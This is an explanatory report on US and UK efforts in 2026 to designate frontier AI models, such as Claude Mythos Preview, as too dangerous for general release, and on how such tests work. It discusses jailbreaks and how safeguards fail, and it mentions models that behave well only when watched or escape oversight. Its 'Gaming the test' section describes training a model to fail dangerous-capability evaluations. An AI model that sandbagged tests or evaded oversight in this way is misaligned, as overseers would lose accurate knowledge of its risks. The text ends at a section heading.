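# Government certification of frontier AI models as too dangerous for general release

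## What a danger designation is and how governments came to consider one

A danger designation is an official finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) model is too dangerous to offer to the general public, together with the resulting restrictions. The phrase is only descriptive and covers findings of any legal form. The United States seems to have gone furthest towards making such designations. In June 2026 alone, the federal government created a category for AI models with advanced hacking skills, forced one company to switch off two models three days after their launch, and asked a second company to keep a third model from most of its customers.

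### Frontier models, release and safeguards

The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this benchmark moves over time. A model at the frontier in 2019 would be unremarkable now.

A model is on general release when any customer or member of the public can use it. The model usually stays on computers the developer controls, and people send it requests over the internet, so the developer can cut off a customer or shut down the whole service. In a restricted release, only named or approved users have access. Officials and companies often call them trusted partners.

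Some developers publish the model's weights instead. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take them back. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that came close to the best of its day. The technology site Techzine observed that no export control could have undone the release. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026), the lawyer Katherine Forrest likewise warns regulators that action after release will not always work, least of all against open models. A finding of danger therefore has little effect on an open-weight model unless it comes before release, whereas it can be applied to a hosted model at any time.

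Safeguards are the measures around a model that limit dangerous use. The AI company Anthropic describes several in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, reviews past usage for patterns of misuse, and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request or an output looks harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a margin for error. Judging whether a model is too dangerous means judging it together with its safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

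A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, which may be harmless, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks. If that is right, officials learn little from the fact that a model can be jailbroken, and they need to know how much the jailbreak unlocks and for whom.

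### The opposite of a safety certificate

When US officials first discussed vetting AI models in 2026, they described it as a form of safety approval. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in May that new models might go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Claims Journal reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines.

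Under a system of danger designations, every model may go on sale unless an official finds a reason to stop it, and even then some people may keep using it. A product that needs a safety certificate, by contrast, stays off the market until the certificate arrives. Designations therefore require the government to find the danger, whereas drug-style approval requires the developer to produce the evidence. This also changes the effect of a slow agency, which lets models through instead of holding products up. Customers can't infer much from the absence of a designation, because officials may have tested the model and found nothing alarming, or may never have examined it.

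A danger designation is more like a drug's prescription-only label than drug approval, because the label limits who can buy the drug but leaves it on sale. Unlike a prescription-only label, however, the designation also implies that the AI model is unusually capable, which is why some critics suspect developers of calling their models dangerous to advertise them.

### Four forms of restriction

Four things can keep a frontier model from the public: the developer's own decision, a government request, a binding order, and a formal certificate under a statute. They differ in who decides and what happens to a developer who refuses.

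In April 2026, Anthropic chose to withhold a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Nothing outside the company compelled it to do so. In a footnote to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, Anthropic wrote that the decision was also not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has adopted for dangerous capabilities. A developer that withholds a model voluntarily can reverse that decision at any time.

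A government request has no legal force, but a company may have good reasons to comply. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more organisations, according to *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (The Next Web). It reportedly objected because of security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, Axios, 2026). In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. This was the first such request before a launch, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). The White House lifted the restriction on 8 July (*Scoop*, Axios, 2026).

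It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company withheld a model by its own choice or at a government's request. Anthropic presented withholding Mythos Preview as its own decision. Three days later, Hassett told Fox News that the government's precautions included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials "have figured everything out", as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported. Both accounts may be true, because Anthropic had been talking to officials before the announcement and could have made its own decision to withhold the model and also promised the government it would do so.

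On 12 June the US government used export-control powers to issue a binding order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

A formal certificate would rest on a statute that set the test for danger, named the agency to apply it, and imposed restrictions on any model found dangerous. No state appears to issue one. The closest equivalent is the "covered frontier model" designation in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a threshold. But the order is not a statute, developers take part voluntarily, and the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial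 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and notes that the order does not define the category it creates. The thresholds are secret, as The Next Web reported in August, and the White House chose not to publish the voluntary framework for applying them, according to Fortune (2026).

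The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, argues that the order, the June shutdown and the request to OpenAI amount to de facto licensing. That may well describe the pressure on developers, but it is not formal certification, because developers still have no published test to meet and no statute to cite.

### GPT-2 and the first withheld model

Developers began to withhold models as dangerous well before governments took an interest. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue almost any opening in plausible prose, though it needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and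 its training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company's announcement, listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and mass-produced spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to buy time for discussion. In May 2019 it moved to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used each. The public got a version with 345 million parameters while selected partners studied the two largest.

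*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 model, which it had not yet released. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had also replicated it. In November OpenAI published the full model with its weights and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, at 6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10.

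Nobody saw the feared wave of misuse from GPT-2 within nine months, though OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The broader worry about language models has proved better founded. Techzine counts convincing phishing emails and deepfakes among the harms that later models helped to spread. The delay probably did little to stop determined abusers, since so many groups could copy the model. Whether it did any good is hard to say, because we can't know what would have happened without a staged release.

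### Claude Mythos Preview and the turn in Washington

Dario Amodei, one of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, was running Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The danger was more concrete than GPT-2's ability to write plausible prose. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance and could often write the code to exploit them.

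Anthropic said it withheld the model because the skill that helps defenders find and repair software flaws could also help attackers find them first and break in. It therefore limited the model to defensive work by its launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and by more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Other dangers played little part in the decision. In the system card, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons to be low even if the model went on general release.

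Most of this evidence came from Anthropic itself. The three flaws it described in detail were real enough for the maintainers to patch, but for many others it published only cryptographic hashes, which would let it prove later what it had known. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say", and complained that outsiders could not test the model. The later record favours Anthropic somewhat. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which the company published on 2 June 2026, reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, although that count is also Anthropic's own. The same post said that no developer Anthropic knew of had safeguards good enough for general release of such a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, which is hard to reconcile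 with that statement, even given that it had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch.

On the day of the Mythos Preview announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest US banks to make sure they were preparing for attacks. Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the financial system, and that the meeting was not part of the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that week.

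This was a sharp turn for an administration that had rescinded President Biden's AI safety order on its first day. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change to models that can search for security flaws very quickly. It reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos, which weakened the case for relying on one company's restraint. Marcus had doubts about the danger, but he too had concluded in April that without government oversight the public was at the mercy of individual chief executives. Officials also wanted to use the model to test federal networks, which helps explain why they settled on early access and a say in choosing partners. The drug-style licence Hassett had suggested met resistance from the industry and within the White House, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts, and the order Trump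 signed in June was voluntary.

### Main events from April 2026

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release and opens it to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve chiefs meet bank leaders about the model | Bloomberg |
| Late April | White House opposes access for roughly 70 more organisations | The Next Web |
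| 5 May | Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Axios |
| 21 May | White House calls off the planned signing of an AI security order | CSIS |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends its partner programme to about 150 new organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | Anthropic |
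| 12 June | US government applies export controls to both models; Anthropic disables them | Anthropic |
| 25 June | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | Center for American Progress |
| 26 June | US government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | US government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
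| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general release | Anthropic |
| 8 July | US government lifts its restrictions on GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 9 July | OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 on general release | Fortune |
| 21 July | Google says it gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release | Fortune |
| 3 August | White House says its voluntary framework is complete but does not disclose the contents | The Next Web |
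| 4 August | Officials review the framework with AI companies | Fortune |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities for security professionals | Anthropic |

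## How a government could decide that a model is too dangerous

The official US test for danger is secret, and the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). However, developers' published danger thresholds and the British government's published test results for Mythos Preview indicate what such a test needs. An assessor has to choose a type of harm, measure how much the model could contribute to it, check whether the safeguards hold, estimate how much risk the model adds beyond what people can already do, and compare the result with a threshold.

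### Choosing the harm

A model can be dangerous in one field and harmless in another. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for its hacking skills, not for any help with weapons, so an official who assessed only weapons risks would have approved its release. The category in Executive Order 14409 depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen.

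Developers' own policies cover a wider range of dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve of them by a research group that tests AI models, found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, adds loss of control, in which a model escapes or subverts its developer's oversight. Loss of control is awkward to test because the test has to establish what the model would do by itself, whereas a cyber or biology test measures what a person could do with the model's help. Some developers also worry about models that behave well only when someone is monitoring them, because such a model could pass the test and still be dangerous.

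The assessor also has to decide whose abilities matter. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers helping novices create a known threat, while its "Critical" threshold includes helping experts develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that patiently teaches standard laboratory methods might greatly improve a novice's chances without teaching an expert anything new.

### Measuring what the model can do

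The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, and no model could complete any of these before April 2025.

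These challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would require about 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

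The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Officials could therefore disagree widely about how dangerous the model was.

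The score also depends on how much the testers spend. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. So this kind of test gives a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and a well-funded attacker might get better results from it.

Test results also depend on which version of the model the testers receive. In AISI's first report, Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial network. By June, AISI had reported that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed it in three of ten attempts, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes. Some public test results for Mythos Preview came from an earlier, weaker snapshot of the model.

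Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to compile all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

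Those intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Epoch AI is still confident that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. It thinks people who saw the two models as equals had either looked at the weaker snapshot or relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. The models' scores differed more clearly on newer, harder benchmarks.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may have caused the increase, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview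 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

The outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's case for withholding the model. Epoch AI concluded that wide release would probably have forced defenders to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. This conclusion is a forecast of how attackers and defenders would respond, which none of the fifteen benchmarks measures.

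### Testing the model or testing the product

Whether a government finds a model too dangerous can depend heavily on exactly what the assessor tests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. When a Fable 5 user makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted.

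A government's decision could depend on whether it tests the underlying model or the product. On CyScenarioBench, a set of attack tasks from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, according to figures that Epoch AI took from Anthropic's launch post. Under a hypothetical limit of 25%, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would both fail if the government tested the underlying model without safeguards. If it tested the products, and Fable 5 handed every risky request to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would score about 16.6% and pass, while Mythos 5 would fail.

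The best argument for testing the underlying model is that safeguards can stop working. Users find jailbreaks, developers loosen filters that annoy customers, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. Anthropic warns that good safeguards don't make a model safe if someone can steal it or secretly copy it. For an open-weight model, this test is the only one of much use, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

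On the other hand, the public only gets the model with its safeguards in place. A government that looked at capability alone would restrict every strong model, however good its safeguards, so developers would have less reason to improve safeguards. Anthropic's framework would have regulators judge the risk of models "as deployed", with their safeguards counted. That suits a company that sells a dangerous model with safeguards, but the company's interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

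Assessors can use both tests. Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a capability test establishes whether a model has reached the "High" level, and OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The decision to deploy then depends heavily on the test of the safeguards, for which no agreed scale exists. Anthropic said after the June shutdown that it had started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common standard for the severity of jailbreaks. Until officials have such a standard, they can't easily tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one, which was the main issue in the dispute over Fable 5.

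### Added risk

A model that gives correct instructions for something dangerous may add little risk if the same instructions are in a textbook. Assessors therefore try to compare what people can do with and without the model. Some developers run uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with ordinary tools. The difference between the groups' results estimates the model's contribution. In biology, the trials have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task, so they don't directly measure what officials want to know.

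The result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. A government could instead use whatever is on the market today, but it might then approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose that an attacker had a 10% chance of success in 2021, and that each of five generations of models raises this by three percentage points. An assessor who compares each model with its predecessor sees only three-point increases and may approve all five, even though together they raise the chance to 25%. An assessor who uses the 2021 baseline would see a 15-point increase by the fifth model.

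A fixed baseline, however, flags models even when withholding them would achieve very little. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese AI systems level with the best US models on cybersecurity. If that was right, an attacker refused an American model could have used a Chinese one. But this depends heavily on which US models the evaluators used, since Epoch AI found Mythos Preview to be far ahead of GPT-5.5.

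It seems best to compare the model with both a fixed baseline and a current one. The fixed baseline shows how dangerous the world has become, and the current one shows how much restricting this particular model would help.

### Where to draw the line

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest threshold to apply. Anthropic proposes to cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute afterwards. But compute doesn't measure safeguards, so it can't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic also expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. It uses the figure only to decide which companies must test their models,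 which is probably the right use for it.

A benchmark score is a more direct measure of danger. The policies of two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on such scores. The scores are precise, and another laboratory can repeat the test, but benchmarks quickly become outdated. Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, so a threshold based on it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Nobody knows how to convert scores into harm either, such as how many more attacks would succeed if a model's score rose from 60% to 70%.

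Thresholds based on added risk avoid that problem because they describe what the model lets people do, but their wording is vaguer. Microsoft's policy rates a model "High" if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a person of medium skill who wants to make a known weapon, and "Medium" if it gives "some assistance" to an existing expert. Two honest assessors could read the same trial results and disagree about the rating.

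In principle, the quantity that matters most is expected harm. Google DeepMind's policy comes near it with a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that refers to additional "expected harm at severe scale". For each kind of disaster, an assessor would take the probability with the model, subtract the probability without it, and multiply by the damage:

expected added harm = sum over disasters of (probability with the model − probability without it) × damage

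For example, a model that adds a 1-in-500 chance per year of a $500 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. That is worse than a model certain to cause $600 million of ordinary fraud a year, even though the first model will most likely do no damage in any given year. But the 1-in-500 figure is a guess, because there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to estimate it, and a small change in the guess can change which model is judged worse.

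### Anthropic's draft threshold

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the block.

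The word "imminent" in the October wording probably matters more than the figures for damage and deaths. Anthropic's own framework, published in June, had suggested that an agency might act when a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring that the harm be imminent. Under the October wording, the government would probably have struggled to block even Mythos Preview. AISI had shown that the model could take over an undefended practice network, but that was far from evidence that a billion-dollar attack was about to happen. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) instead criticised the figures, joking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths were apparently not a problem, but this objection is weak because it applies to any cut-off.

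Other critics focused on the court. The judge would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This seems to be the most serious flaw, because it favours release in every close case. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that when risks can't be undone, the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

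Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and would not free companies from liability. He defended a demanding standard, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. But he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds. He promised to revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but did not firmly promise to change the threshold.

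California's figures were written for a different purpose. The state's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. A high figure does limited damage in that law because it only narrows what a company has to write about. In a rule on blocking models, the same figure determines which dangers the government cannot act on.

### Who could do the testing

In the United States, developers can voluntarily submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way thinks is too little to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year (Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*). He notes that the June order against Fable 5 followed another company's report of a jailbreak rather than a systematic evaluation.

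By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its position had become shakier. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press investigation (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). An assessor in that position may still do good technical work, but outsiders can do little to check it, and a developer that has fallen out with the White House has reason to doubt an unfavourable result.

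The National Security Agency (NSA) can draw on classified knowledge of real attacks, which no public benchmark can reproduce. However, under Executive Order 14409 its director sets the standard for a covered frontier model and also decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time while a developer waits to launch.

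AISI has been the most open of the three about its results on Mythos Preview, but the British government can't order an American company to withhold a model from Americans. AISI also depends on what developers give it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

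Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything and retrain the model themselves, which is the best way to uncover abilities that ordinary questioning misses. More access and more time make evaluators less likely to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities, because they can rerun tests that went wrong and are less likely to mistake a refusal for an inability. But more access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator who can switch off the safeguards could misuse the resulting dangerous model or leak the methods.

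### Gaming the test

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but if a high score brings restrictions, a developer that wants to sell its model has a reason to score badly. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, told Axios that laboratories might "game" the benchmarks to escape regulation.

A company could make its model seem less dangerous by training it to refuse or fail the specific tasks in the test, while leaving similar abilities intact. It could also submit an early snapshot and keep improving the model afterwards. The confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview shows how much difference this could make, though nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A company could also grant only a few days of black-box access, or choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls choosing a lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators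 and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases. Its October draft was much weaker on this point because it let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Keeping the test secret, as the NSA does, makes it harder to train a model to fail. It also stops outside experts from finding errors in the test and developers from checking their own models in advance. Anyone can criticise a published benchmark, but developers can also prepare for it. One example is DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks that the company Scale AI made through a partnership with CAISSI and released in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A possible compromise is to publish what the test covers and some old questions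 but keep the current questions secret, as schools have long done with exams.

### How often a danger finding would be wrong

Even an honest test makes mistakes, and when dangerous models are rare, the mistakes can outnumber the correct findings. Suppose that a government reviews 20 models, of which two are really dangerous. Its test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 15% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the test would be a respectable one. On average, the results are:

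| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Not dangerous | 2.7 | 15.3 | 18 |
| Total | 4.5 | 15.5 | 20 |

The government flags 4.5 models, of which only 1.8, or 40%, are dangerous. The test is still useful because flagging a model raises the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to 40%, while passing it lowers the chance to about 1.3%. But if the government publicly labels every flagged model "too dangerous for general release", 60% of those labels are wrong.

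The government should still take the flags seriously. If a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, it may well be worth delaying 2.7 harmless models for a few weeks to stop 1.8 dangerous ones. A 40% chance that a flagged model is dangerous can justify a temporary hold, but it is weak grounds for publicly labeling the model dangerous, because customers and investors will read the label as fact. Officials could publish how confident they are along with the label, or describe the model as held for further testing.

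They could also test the flagged models again. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, it flags about 1.6 dangerous models and 0.4 harmless ones, so 80% of the models that fail both tests are dangerous. However, the two tests together miss 19% of dangerous models, up from 10% with one test. The 80% figure would also be lower if both tests used similar benchmarks, because a harmless model that looked dangerous the first time would tend to look dangerous again. This is a good reason to have a different body run the second test with different methods.

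The share of flagged models that are actually dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are. If five of the 20 were dangerous, two-thirds of the models flagged by the same test would be dangerous. As models become more capable, the test's flags could therefore become more reliable because more of the models are dangerous.

A real government would not know its own error rates. If it withholds a model and no disaster follows, it can't tell whether the restriction worked or the model was harmless. Sexton argues that decisions to block or release a model should be time-bound and as reversible as possible. With a time limit, officials would have to retest restricted models and would find some of the wrong labels.

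## The designation procedure under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 contains the whole designation procedure. It is less than a page long and leaves most of the detail to officials. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other partners. The order sets no end date for a designation, so no deadline requires officials to retest a restricted model.

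### The text of the order

Section 3(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share this work. The NSA director then decides whether a model is covered, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA but does not need their agreement.

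Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the choice of threshold, and the order never clearly names the official who rules on a particular model. Section 3(b) mentions only "the Federal Government". Commentators generally assume that the NSA director also rules on individual models, which is probably what the drafters meant, since the NSA has the expertise to apply a secret hacking test.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

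Section 2(c) directs officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The designation therefore also identifies models that defenders should have. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, and the disclaimer in section 3(c) applies only to section 3. An official who wants to stop a model can't rely on the order but may be able to use another legal power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls ten days after Trump signed the order.

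### One model's path through the procedure

Larch, an imaginary American company, has trained a hosted model with strong hacking skills. It plans to give access to partner companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

Larch first decides whether to tell the government about the model. It has no duty to do so, and the order gives the NSA no right to demand access. But the threshold is secret, so Larch has to ask the government if it wants to know whether the model is covered.

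If Larch asks whether its model is covered, officials run the classified benchmark. The order has them share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so Larch may get a yes or a no without reasons. The order also sets no deadline for the answer, since its 30-day period applies to government access to models that are already covered. Its text would allow officials to spend two months deciding whether the model was covered and then ask for 30 days to study it.

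Designation does not by itself stop a developer from selling the model to anyone, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. If the developer thinks the finding is wrong, perhaps because the testers used an early snapshot, the order provides no hearing, second tester or appeal. Section 5(c) also prevents the developer from suing under the order itself, though it might have claims under other laws.

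Larch may then give the government access, from 30 January at the earliest if it keeps to its March date. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that Larch could face probing questions about its model's architecture and training data, and that a federal collection of such details could attract attackers. If officials find something alarming on the 29th day, the order gives them no power to extend the period and does not require Larch to change the model or postpone the launch.

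Larch and the officials also "collaborate" on the list of trusted partners. The order contains no criteria for the list and no way to settle a disagreement. If Larch wants to include a European bank and the officials object, they can only try to persuade Larch to leave it out.

On 1 April Larch puts the model on general release, a step for which the order has no procedure. The 30 days end when partners get the model, and section 3 does not mention its later release to everyone else. The order would allow a covered model to reach the public one day after it reached the partners, with the designation still in force. The order also has no procedure for removing the designation.

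Larch has almost no obligations or protections under this procedure because the order formally gives officials nothing to refuse. Licensing laws usually give applicants a deadline, written reasons and an appeal because the agency can refuse them.

### From 90 days to 30

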